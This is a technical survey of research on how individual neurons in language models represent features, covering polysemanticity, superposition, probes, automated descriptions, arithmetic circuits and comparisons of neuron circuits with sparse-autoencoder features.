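Chance mixing persists easily in this setup because each training input contains only one feature, so two features on opposite sides of a neuron never cause an error. If they sometimes occurred together, sharing the neuron would cause errors, and training would probably separate some of the pairs. This sharing also requires neurons that can take negative values, which hidden ReLU neurons can't do but the gated neurons of many language models can. A researcher who describes the positive and negative poles of a gated neuron separately would count a neuron shared this way as two clean poles.

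Polysemantic neurons can therefore arise by chance, as well as from the overlapping and rotated features that *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that neuron labels alone don't establish how many features a layer stores or how their directions are arranged, so the labels can't identify the cause. To demonstrate superposition, a researcher has to recover more features from the layer than it has neurons.

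### Conditions and expected outcomes

"Proved" in this table means proved for the simplified networks described, and "measured" means observed in small trained networks.

| Condition | Expected outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, non-negative activations with activity and weight costs; features reach their extremes in every combination | One feature per neuron | Proved |
| The same costs, but the range condition fails | At least some mixed neurons | Proved |
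| ReLU network with both costs; features vary over their full ranges | Mostly separate neurons, sometimes only in later layers | Measured |
| tanh, two classes that a straight line can separate, little noise | Every neuron follows the class | Measured |
| ReLU, no activity cost, every signal connected to every neuron | Mixed neurons | Measured |
| ReLU, one task in several contexts | Neurons active in all contexts or all but one | Proved in part, with simulation |
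| More stored features than neurons | Not every feature can have its own neuron | Proved |
| Rare features and too few dimensions | Features share dimensions | Measured |
| Enough neurons, features that never occur together, a penalty on absolute activations | Some neurons mixed by chance | Measured |
| The same, but features sometimes occur together | Fewer neurons mixed by chance | Conjectured |
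| Large language models with more features than neurons | Superposition causes much of the mixing | Conjectured |

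## Survey the neurons of a language model, on text and on arithmetic

There is no complete list of features for text, so a researcher has to guess what a neuron responds to and then test the guess. A language model also learns arithmetic from ordinary text, but here a researcher can run every sum of two-digit numbers and look for waves in the neurons' activations, as with modular addition.

### Read the strongest examples

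The quickest way to guess what a neuron responds to is to run a large body of text through the model and read the passages where the neuron is most active. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly this can mislead. In the smallest model of Pythia, a family of open language models, a neuron in an early layer looked very specific because 16 of its 20 strongest examples in 10 billion tokens of text were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". But the neuron also fires for many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors".

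Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the examples that activate it most strongly. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, and treated each channel as a neuron. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image, whether for better or worse.

| Images that activate the neuron most | Share of the neuron's total effect |
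|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Each of the top 100 images matters about eight times as much as an average image, but together they account for very little. Weaker activations can also mean something different. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals.

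These percentages may not hold for language models, because if a neuron stays near zero on most tokens, its strongest examples could account for more of its effect. But the Pythia neuron shows that the basic problem exists in text too.

### Test the guess with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether a feature is present, for example whether the text is in French. Gurnee and colleagues allowed each probe to use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe uses only the neuron that best detects the feature. They scored each probe by precision, the share of flagged tokens that have the feature, and recall, the share of tokens with the feature that the probe flags. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

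High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron that responded to all passive verbs also responded to neighbouring prepositions. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower than the label.

A neuron can score well on a rare feature and still fire often on something else. Suppose one token in 1,000 belongs to the title of a scientific paper, and a neuron fires on all of these tokens and on 0.1% of the others. In a test set with equal numbers of title and non-title tokens, its precision is 99.9%. In ordinary text, half of its activations have nothing to do with titles. The team found a title neuron like this, with an F1 score above 0.95, even though titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, so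 the neuron was probably clean but the label was too narrow.

Probes that use several neurons are harder to interpret. If a group of neurons detects athletes but no single neuron does, the feature may be spread over polysemantic neurons, or the group may consist of clean neurons for different sports, only one of which fires for each athlete. The team found such sport neurons. However, average activations for each token showed that these neurons responded to their sport in general, and that the supposed hockey neuron was closer to a Canada neuron.

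A neuron's output weights provide a separate check. Multiplying them by the matrix that turns the residual stream into scores shows which next tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Neurons that fired on sentence-ending punctuation mostly raised the scores of capitalised words, but they also raised those of a few lowercase words such as "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that they also help predict web addresses.

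### Have another model write the description

Checking neurons by hand is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of them. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), one of the first automated approaches, from 2023, used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. The method has three steps:

1. Show a language model the passages that activate the neuron most, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
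2. Give a second model, the simulator, only this description and some new text, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
3. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A stricter version replaces the real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the output of the network changes.

A description's score depends heavily on the choice of new text. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad but can still score well. For a rare feature that is either on or off, the correlation is roughly the square root of precision times recall, and the broad description has a recall of 1. If 80% of the occurrences of "stop" in the test text follow "don't" or "won't", the description scores 0.89. If only 5% do, it scores 0.22. Test passages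 in which the neuron is known to fire will therefore inflate the scores of broad descriptions.

Oikarinen and Weng report that most descriptions from the 2023 work scored close to zero on the stricter measure when the test used only random passages. Scores also fell sharply as the models studied got larger, according to the Bau Lab course notes *Automated Interpretability*. In image models, Oikarinen and Weng got better results by describing a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, such as some "dog" plus some "pet". For ResNet-50, this raised the correlation to 0.38, from at most 0.19 with earlier methods. These descriptions still scored only 0.07 on the stricter measure, where 1 is perfect. Oikarinen and Weng attribute much of the shortfall to neurons that have no simple explanation.

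*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides descriptions of every neuron in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to write them, and its descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. Writing descriptions is therefore no longer the main limit on surveying neurons. But matching an expert doesn't show that the neurons are clean, because a polysemantic neuron is hard for the expert to describe too.

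A description can also predict activations without identifying neurons that affect the model's behaviour. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used GPT-4's descriptions to choose neurons for a given concept, then intervened on them. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Choosing neurons by how well their activations correlated with the concept worked much better. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is still hundreds of neurons. The researchers found no task where changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

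### Mixed neurons early, context neurons in the middle

The probing study tested for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, but the study is still useful because it found mixed neurons and apparently clean ones in different parts of the same networks.

Neurons in the early layers mixed unrelated features the most. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", but not to either word without the other. Many neurons that seemed to be almost perfect detectors of one phrase also fired for many unrelated phrases when tested on a wider range of text. The model can still recognise a phrase because several neurons respond to it, and each also responds to a different set of other phrases. For example, adding the activations of three neurons in one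 layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample.

Two different two-word phrases can't end at the same token, so they can share neurons without ever being present together. Features also share dimensions in the small compression models of Elhage and colleagues when they rarely occur together. Such models also predict that layers using superposition will have large input weights and strongly negative biases. The first quarter of the Pythia layers showed this pattern much more than the rest. This evidence is indirect because the pattern is a symptom of superposition, not a count of the stored features.

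In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to respond only to one type of text, such as French, code in the Go language or patent documents. In the smallest model, setting the French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other text. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. A French neuron also fires on French names in English text. The team stresses that ruling out every rare second meaning is extremely difficult.

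On average, probes needed fewer neurons per feature as models grew, but results for parts of speech and two-word phrases hardly changed. A broad feature may also split as models grow. A small model might use one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model, even if each of those neurons were cleaner.

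### Neurons that recur across training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues searched for neurons that reappear when the same model is trained from a different random start. They ran 100 million tokens through five copies of GPT-2-medium and compared every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four. For each neuron, they took its highest correlation with any neuron in another copy and subtracted its highest correlation with any direction from a randomly mixed version of that copy's layers. They called the neuron universal if this difference, averaged over the other four copies, was above 0.5.

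Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but higher in GPT-2-small, at 4.2%, which the team could not explain. They take the low shares as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong units for most of a model's behaviour.

The threshold alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because a neuron can be clean in one model and have no counterpart in another. The distribution of pre-activations is better evidence. For neurons that didn't recur, it was close to a bell curve, as expected from a mixture of many small contributions. The recurring neurons had pre-activations that were usually below zero and occasionally far above it, as a detector for one specific feature would.

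To find out what the recurring neurons do, the team wrote several hundred automated tests, each of which labels every token yes or no. They scored a test by how much of the variance in a neuron's activation disappears once the label is known. This resembles the variance share used to sort neurons in modular addition, except that the list of candidates is incomplete. The main types were:

- **Single-token neurons**, mostly in the first two layers, which fire for one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there is a recurring neuron that responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens starting with it.
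- **Position neurons**, in the first three layers, which depend on how far into the text the token is.
- **Previous-token neurons**, mostly in layers 4 to 6, which respond to the token before the current one.
- **Syntax neurons**, spread over all layers, for properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms.
- **Topic neurons**, for subjects such as medicine or places in Canada.
- **Prediction and suppression neurons**, which raise or lower the scores of a related set of next tokens, such as years. Prediction neurons become common after the middle of the network, and suppression neurons dominate at the very end.

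A few other neurons have roles that their activations alone don't reveal. One neuron in the last layer has large output weights but hardly changes the relative scores of the possible next tokens. It increases the length of the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation shrinks all the scores and makes the model's prediction less certain.

Several recurring neurons often respond to the same token, forming a family. In modular addition, a family needs several neurons to cover different phases, but it is unclear why several neurons share a token here. Weight decay could favour spreading a feature over several neurons, or the neurons could be independent estimates whose errors average out. They could also differ in rarer features that the comparison missed. Few of the neurons have nearly identical weights, which the team takes as support for the last two explanations, but they tested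 none of the three directly.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training. Their number rose steadily, especially in deeper layers, and most neurons that recurred at one point in training still recurred later. Setting the recurring neurons to zero changed the model's predictions, while setting all the others to zero reportedly changed little. The second result is surprising if the others are the great majority, as they were in the 2024 study, and it needs replication.

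The 2026 surveys of current open models reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. Cammarata estimated that 90% of neuron poles are clean, based on what activates each neuron, while inneratom-ai counted how many neurons a model needs for each token. Neither result contradicts the 1.3% figure for GPT-2-medium, which is the share of neurons with a close match in other training runs.

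### Waves in the outputs of layers

Arithmetic allows a closer comparison with the toy task. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 48-layer GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.7% accuracy on held-out sums. They converted the output of each attention layer and each MLP into scores for the candidate answers, then applied a Fourier transform across the candidates.

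Ordinary addition has no fixed modulus, so it is easier to describe a wave by its period, the distance between peaks. Apart from very long waves, the strongest had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2 separates even from odd answers, and one of period 10 depends only on the last digit. The long waves favour numbers of roughly the right size. The researchers then removed short or long waves from the layers' outputs:

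| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

In this model, the MLPs therefore mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly supplies the last digit. The errors fit this account. Without long waves in the MLPs, answers were often off by 10, 50 or 100, and without short waves in attention, they were off by less than 6.

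The waves came from pre-training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same design on addition alone, starting from random weights, the model had no strong short waves and reached 94.4% accuracy. GPT-2-small trained from scratch reached only 54%, but it reached 100% in all five runs when they gave it the number vectors of a pre-trained model and kept them fixed during training. Those vectors already contain waves of periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. In modular addition, by contrast, networks develop waves without pre-training.

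None of this shows whether individual neurons can be grouped by frequency. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, so the same output could come from neurons that each have one frequency or from neurons that each mix all of them.

### Waves in single neurons

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at the neurons. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 through three models without fine-tuning. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

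They first modelled GPT-J's representation of a number a in the residual stream as a straight line in a plus circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle gives a helix, so they call this a generalised helix. To test it, they ran GPT-J on a different sum, a′ + b, and replaced the vector at a′ with the vector for a. This raised the score of the answer a + b by 8.3. Using only the fitted helix raised it by 7.2, compared with 6.1 for principal components and 3.1 for a polynomial.

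Next, they identified the 4,587 neurons that mattered most for addition, about 1% of the total. With all other neurons held at their averages, GPT-J still solved 80% of the prompts. They fitted each important neuron's pre-activation with

N(a, b) = Σₜ [cₜt + Σ_T c_Tt cos(2π(t − d_Tt)/T)],

where t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, and T for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The c's are heights and the d's shift the waves. Replacing the real pre-activations with these fits kept about 75% of the performance.

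So waves describe GPT-J's neurons fairly well, but not as well as they describe those in the toy network of Nanda and colleagues, where a similar replacement left accuracy unchanged. The GPT-J formula also allows each neuron 12 waves and three straight lines, while the toy fit allowed one frequency, so a good fit in GPT-J doesn't show that a neuron belongs to one frequency family.

Two further results do resemble the toy task. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 depend mainly on a and b separately, while those in later layers depend mainly on a + b. A neuron also often raises and lowers the scores of candidate answers with the same period as its largest wave in a + b, much as input and output frequencies match in modular addition.

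Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, although they could not isolate the step that turns waves in a and b into waves in a + b. The evidence is weakest for Llama, where a helix in a + b explains less of the model's behaviour. They suggest that Llama's gated MLPs may use other methods, but did not test this.

Anyone repeating the analysis should choose the range of numbers carefully. The wave of period 2 stood out when the transform covered 360 numbers but not 361, because an odd count doesn't contain a whole number of waves of period 2.

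### Neurons as separate rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, on all four basic operations, and reached a different conclusion. In the middle and late layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour for one operation. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation.

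The researchers plotted each neuron's activation against the two input numbers and saw simple patterns. One neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Others responded to an even first number, or to results with a given remainder after division by 5. To classify neurons automatically, the researchers multiplied a neuron's activation on each problem by its effect on the score of the correct answer. They then compared the problems with the highest values to the problems that satisfy a given rule, and assigned the rule to the neuron if the overlap was above 0.6. A neuron could receive several rules.

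This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The figure would mean more next to the same count for random directions. The knockout experiments are better evidence:

- Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that satisfy the rule by 29 points on average, from about 95%. Other problems suffered less.
- For a single problem, removing neurons whose rules apply to it did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose rules don't.

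The team describes the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron slightly raises the scores of plausible answers and the correct answer's score is raised the most overall. On problems the model got wrong, more neurons applied on average than on problems it got right, but together they raised the correct answer's score slightly less.

Saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in training all showed the same mechanism. The final set of rule neurons appeared gradually, and the neurons that lasted to the end already accounted for most of the mechanism's effect at earlier stages. The team found no sign that the rules had replaced a different method.

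### One group of neurons per digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) sorted neurons by digit position. They used three-digit sums and differences without carries, and scored each neuron by how well its activation distinguishes between the single-digit problems at one position. A neuron scores highly for the units if it responds similarly to 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, which both have 7 + 1 in the units, and differently to problems with other unit digits.

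They then swapped activations between problems. For example, while the model solved 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If those neurons handle only the units digit, the answer should become 573. The table shows how often the answer changed in exactly the intended digit for addition.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
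| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These rates are for the score threshold that worked best for each group, so they are somewhat optimistic. Even so, probability moved mainly to the intended answer and much less to answers with other digits changed. Swapping the units neurons in Llama 3 8B added 31 points to the probability of the intended answer, but it also added 11 points to the probability of an answer with both the units and tens digits changed.

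Carrying seems to happen elsewhere. When the team took the units activations from 347 + 415, which carries a ten, the model moved mostly towards 572 and much less towards 582, the answer that includes the carried ten.

The groups also depend on how a model writes numbers. The three models in the table produce a three-digit answer as one token, so they need all the digits at once. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time, starting with the hundreds digit. When it was about to write that digit, most of its late neurons depended on the hundreds digit and none passed the test for the units digit.

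### Where the accounts conflict

Waves and units neurons can carry the same information. By the same argument as for modular addition, any function of a number's last digit is a constant plus waves of periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. The short waves that Zhou and colleagues found are among these.

Whether neurons sort by frequency is a stricter question. Calculating the strongest wave's share of the variance for ideal rule neurons, with results spread evenly from 0 to 999, gives very different values:

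| The neuron is active only if the result | Share of the strongest wave |
|---|---|
| is even | 100% |
| leaves remainder 4 after division by 5 | 50% |
| ends in 7 | 22% |
| lies in one range of 30 numbers | 6% |

All four neurons are easy to interpret, but only the first would pass the 85% threshold used for modular addition. If language models contain many neurons like the other three, sorting by frequency would wrongly classify them as mixed.

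How a neuron is described also depends on whether researchers record it before or after the activation function. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted pre-activations, while Nikankin and colleagues classified activations. Suppose a ReLU neuron has the pre-activation cos(2π(s − 4)/5) − 0.6, where s is the result. This is 0.4 if s leaves remainder 4 after division by 5, and negative otherwise. The neuron follows a single wave before the ReLU and a remainder rule after it, so both teams could be right about the same neuron.

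Baeumel and colleagues suggest a similar link between rules and digits. Among their highest-scoring neurons, one that responds to even results belonged to the units group and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. They call this evidence preliminary because they judged a small selection of neurons by eye.

The studies also differ in how many neurons they identify. The digit groups in Llama 3 8B contain about 60% of the neurons in each layer on average, while Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5%. Much of the gap probably comes from the criteria, because a neuron can vary with a digit without contributing much to the answer. The findings on the role of the MLPs are harder to reconcile. In the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, removing short waves from the MLPs barely reduced accuracy, but in GPT-J the MLPs build the waves in a + b, including the short ones. The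 models and their training differ, so each account could be correct for its own model.

Researchers also disagree about whether the models run an algorithm at all. The clock account requires the models to multiply waves in a by waves in b, and nobody has isolated that step in these models. The rules account needs no such step, but it doesn't explain why the neurons' pre-activations fit waves of a few particular periods.

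### Differences from modular addition

Language models differ from the toy networks in many ways at once, so we can't identify a cause by comparing them. The table lists the main differences and whether anyone has varied each one separately.

| Difference | Modular addition | Language models | Tested as a cause of clean or mixed neurons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per neuron | Fewer frequencies than neurons | Probably many more features than neurons | Yes in small networks, where narrower layers mix more. Comparisons between language models of different sizes gave mixed results |
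| List of features | Complete | Unknown for text, partly known for arithmetic | Not a cause, but it limits what researchers can measure |
| Training to convergence | Often continues long after the training examples are correct | Usually stops while predictions are still improving | Not separately. Toy networks lose weak frequencies late in training, and recurring neurons in GPT-2 become more common |
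| Weight decay | Often strong | Usually weaker | Yes in toy networks, which can learn periodic weights without it. In GPT-2 it is only a proposed reason for near-duplicates |
| Depth | Usually one to four layers | Dozens of layers | Yes in toy networks, where later layers combine several kinds of wave. Not separately in the language models here |
| Source of the number vectors | Learned with the task | Learned from general text | Tested in GPT-2 as a cause of accurate addition, but not of single-frequency neurons |
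| Gated MLPs | Absent from the networks described here | Common in recent models | No. Kantamneni and Tegmark only suggest them as a reason why Llama differs |

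## Choose between neurons and learned features when tracing a behaviour

To trace a behaviour, a researcher looks for the units inside a model that produce a particular output and works out how they affect one another. The researcher must first choose which type of unit to look for. For several years most researchers chose learned features, which are the directions that sparse autoencoders learn, because they thought the neurons of language models responded to too many unrelated things to be useful.

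### Why researchers turned to learned features

With superposition, even a perfect list of the neurons behind one answer would include many that also carry unrelated information. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions, called a dictionary, which can in principle give every feature its own direction.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tested this on a transformer with a single block and 512 ReLU neurons. They recorded 8 billion vectors of MLP activations and trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each vector x as

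x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction, and each f is the strength of that direction on the current input. A ReLU computes the strengths, so they are never negative. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, and this penalty keeps most of them at zero. The main dictionary had 4,096 directions, eight for every neuron.

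One learned feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated this feature, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No neuron was as specific to Arabic. The most closely correlated neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and a search through every neuron's 20 strongest examples found only one Arabic passage.

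To compare typical units, one of the researchers scored 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The ranges ran from barely active to the maximum, so a unit couldn't score well on its strongest examples alone. Bricken and colleagues also gave Anthropic's model Claude a description of each unit and asked it which next tokens the unit would make more likely. Finally, they looked for the closest match to each unit in a second transformer, trained from a different random start.

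| Measure | Neurons | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Median annotator score, out of 14 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude's accuracy on next tokens (guessing gives 50%) | 58% | 74% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in the second model | 0.46 | 0.72 |

A score of 0 means the annotator could not guess what the neuron represented. The learned features also reflected more than patterns in the text. When the team shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a new dictionary, they found features for single tokens but could make little sense of the rest.

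This is strong evidence for learned features in that model. But its 512 neurons had to represent all of English, code and dozens of other kinds of text, so there was unusually strong pressure to combine unrelated features in single neurons.

### How small a circuit of neurons can be

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked which units give the smallest working circuit in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. The task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The secretaries near the cars", it should prefer "have" to "has". Each sentence had a partner with the subject switched between singular and plural. For each of four sentence templates, the team used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

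They measured behaviour by the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. Two tests then compare this difference, m, under different conditions:

- **Faithfulness** is (m with only the circuit active − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀).
- **Completeness** is (m with only the circuit removed − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀).

A removed unit is held at its average activation, and m₀ is the difference when all candidate units are removed. Suppose the full model has a difference of 5 and m₀ is 1. If the circuit alone gives 4.8, its faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. If removing the circuit leaves 1.2, its completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the units outside it can't reproduce any of its effect.

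Circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. Earlier studies comparing neurons with autoencoders had used MLP outputs to represent the neurons, although the output space has no preferred axes. One active neuron adds a vector that is nonzero on nearly every output coordinate, so reproducing its effect can take thousands of coordinates. Much of the apparent weakness of neurons therefore came from using MLP outputs instead of activations.

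### A better way to assign credit

Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features at this point. The remaining gap came from integrated gradients, the method for ranking units. It moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the partner sentence, measures how steeply m changes at each step, and multiplies the average slope by the total change in activation. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, each of which requires a backward pass through the network. The result is an estimate that can be noisy in deep models.

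They replaced it with relevance patching (RelP), which needs one backward pass. A single slope can mislead when a function curves. For example, SiLU turns a pre-activation of −1.28 into −0.28, but its curve is flat at that point, so an ordinary slope would give the neuron's inputs no credit for the −0.28.

RelP avoids this by treating curved operations as straight lines through the origin:

1. SiLU multiplies the pre-activation by a factor that depends on the pre-activation. At −1.28 the factor is 0.22. RelP freezes the factor at this value, so the slope becomes 0.22 and the credit is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which is exactly the output.
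2. It freezes the attention weights and the divisor used in normalisation in the same way.
3. Where the network multiplies two quantities, as in a gated neuron, it halves the credit for each. In 3 × 2 = 6, each factor would otherwise get credit for the full 6, and the total would be 12.

The freezing affects only the backward pass. Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

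With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP helped autoencoder features only slightly or not at all, so the two kinds of circuit were about equally small. The neuron circuits also stayed small when the researchers ranked units without using the partner sentences.

The figure of 200 counts the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units. The attention layers also keep running throughout, so the circuit covers only what the MLPs contribute. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the team needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

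### From Dallas to Austin

A small circuit is more useful if a person can understand it. Arora and colleagues tried to interpret circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, using 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to identify the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin.

For the Dallas question, they excluded 12 neurons by hand, as they did for all circuits, and kept the 257 others that each supplied at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. They read the machine-written descriptions of these neurons and picked 23 that seemed especially meaningful, which they sorted into six groups: "capital" (6 neurons), "state" (6), "Dallas" (2), "Texas" (2), "say a capital" (4) and "say Austin" (3). Researchers at Anthropic had found the same categories in a different model with cross-layer transcoders,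 learned features that read from one layer and write to several later ones.

To test the groups, the team multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's most likely answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a large effect by itself. Its description is the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Scaling its activation by factors from 0 to 2 could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas, in most of the 50 questions. This suggests that the model had already identified the state and that the neuron helps it get from the state to the capital.

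### Task groups compared with frequency families

The six groups look like the neuron families of modular addition, but the evidence for them is weaker. Frequency families are found by a calculation over a complete list of candidate frequencies, and they included most of the neurons in Nanda and colleagues' network. The task groups depend on someone reading descriptions, and 234 of the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit belong to none of them.

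The neurons in a task group are also less closely related than neurons that share a frequency. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons to words ending in "un". The neurons in each group belong together on this question, but they would probably fall into different groups on a question about Houston.

Replacing neurons with ideal waves tests whether a frequency label captures nearly everything they contribute, whereas scaling a group of neurons shows only that the group affects the answer. Comparing that effect with the effect of scaling random groups of the same size, drawn from the same 257 neurons, would show how much the sorting matters.

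### Grouping neurons automatically

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later tool from the same team that automates the sorting. For each neuron on each prompt, the tool computes two profiles, which it uses in place of the usual descriptions. One records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other records how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. The profiles capture influences from far back in the text, which matters because in Llama 3.1 8B the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

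ADAG then compares every pair of neurons:

1. It computes the cosine similarity of their input profiles and of their output profiles, and sets negative values to zero.
2. It takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities, which is high only if both are high. For 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.5.
3. It averages the result over all prompts where both neurons appear in the circuit, and feeds the averages to a clustering algorithm. The researcher still has to set the number of groups.

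The harmonic mean separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had fully opposed effects, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs under standard clustering methods.

On the Dallas question, the model normally answers "Austin" with 96.5% probability. Zeroing one automatic group, labelled as the first token of a capital city, changed the top answer to "Texas" at 93.4%. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most other groups had little effect when removed alone.

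However, ADAG's groups are not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which compares a neuron's similarity to its own group with its similarity to the nearest other group, was 0.19. The score is 1 for perfectly distinct groups and about 0 for neurons on the border. The groups are therefore better understood as a convenient way to divide a continuum than as distinct families within the model.

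The labels can also be wrong. The team also studied a prompt about leftover pills that gets the model to give dangerous medical advice in 28% of its replies. Setting 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised that rate to 88%, as expected from their label. But zeroing a group labelled "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%, though its label also implied a rise. A researcher should test each group by intervening on it before trusting its label.

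Automatic grouping is no reason to prefer neurons, because learned features can be grouped automatically too. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) compared automatic groupings with existing human groupings of learned features in 15 circuits from Gemma-2-2B, and found the automatic groups as interpretable as the human ones or slightly more so.

### Objections to the neuron circuits

A neuron can be part of a small circuit and still have several unrelated meanings. Bricken and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose text contains four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each predict a different next token. A model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A and otherwise gives three tokens equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always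 gives two tokens equal probability, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. Even when the team trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, the neurons still responded to several features.

Arora and colleagues' tests would not detect such mixing if the neuron's other meanings never came up in the task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) show a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. If that holds generally, mixing rarely disturbs the trace of a single prompt, but a label that fits a neuron on one prompt may not fit it on another.

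The agreement task is also narrow, since all its sentences follow four templates. Holding a neuron at its average preserves whatever it does equally on every sentence, so neurons that recognise English or the start of a sentence could matter a great deal and never enter the circuit. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a related concern that results from more recent work on neurons depend on the texts researchers choose to test, which matters because they want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

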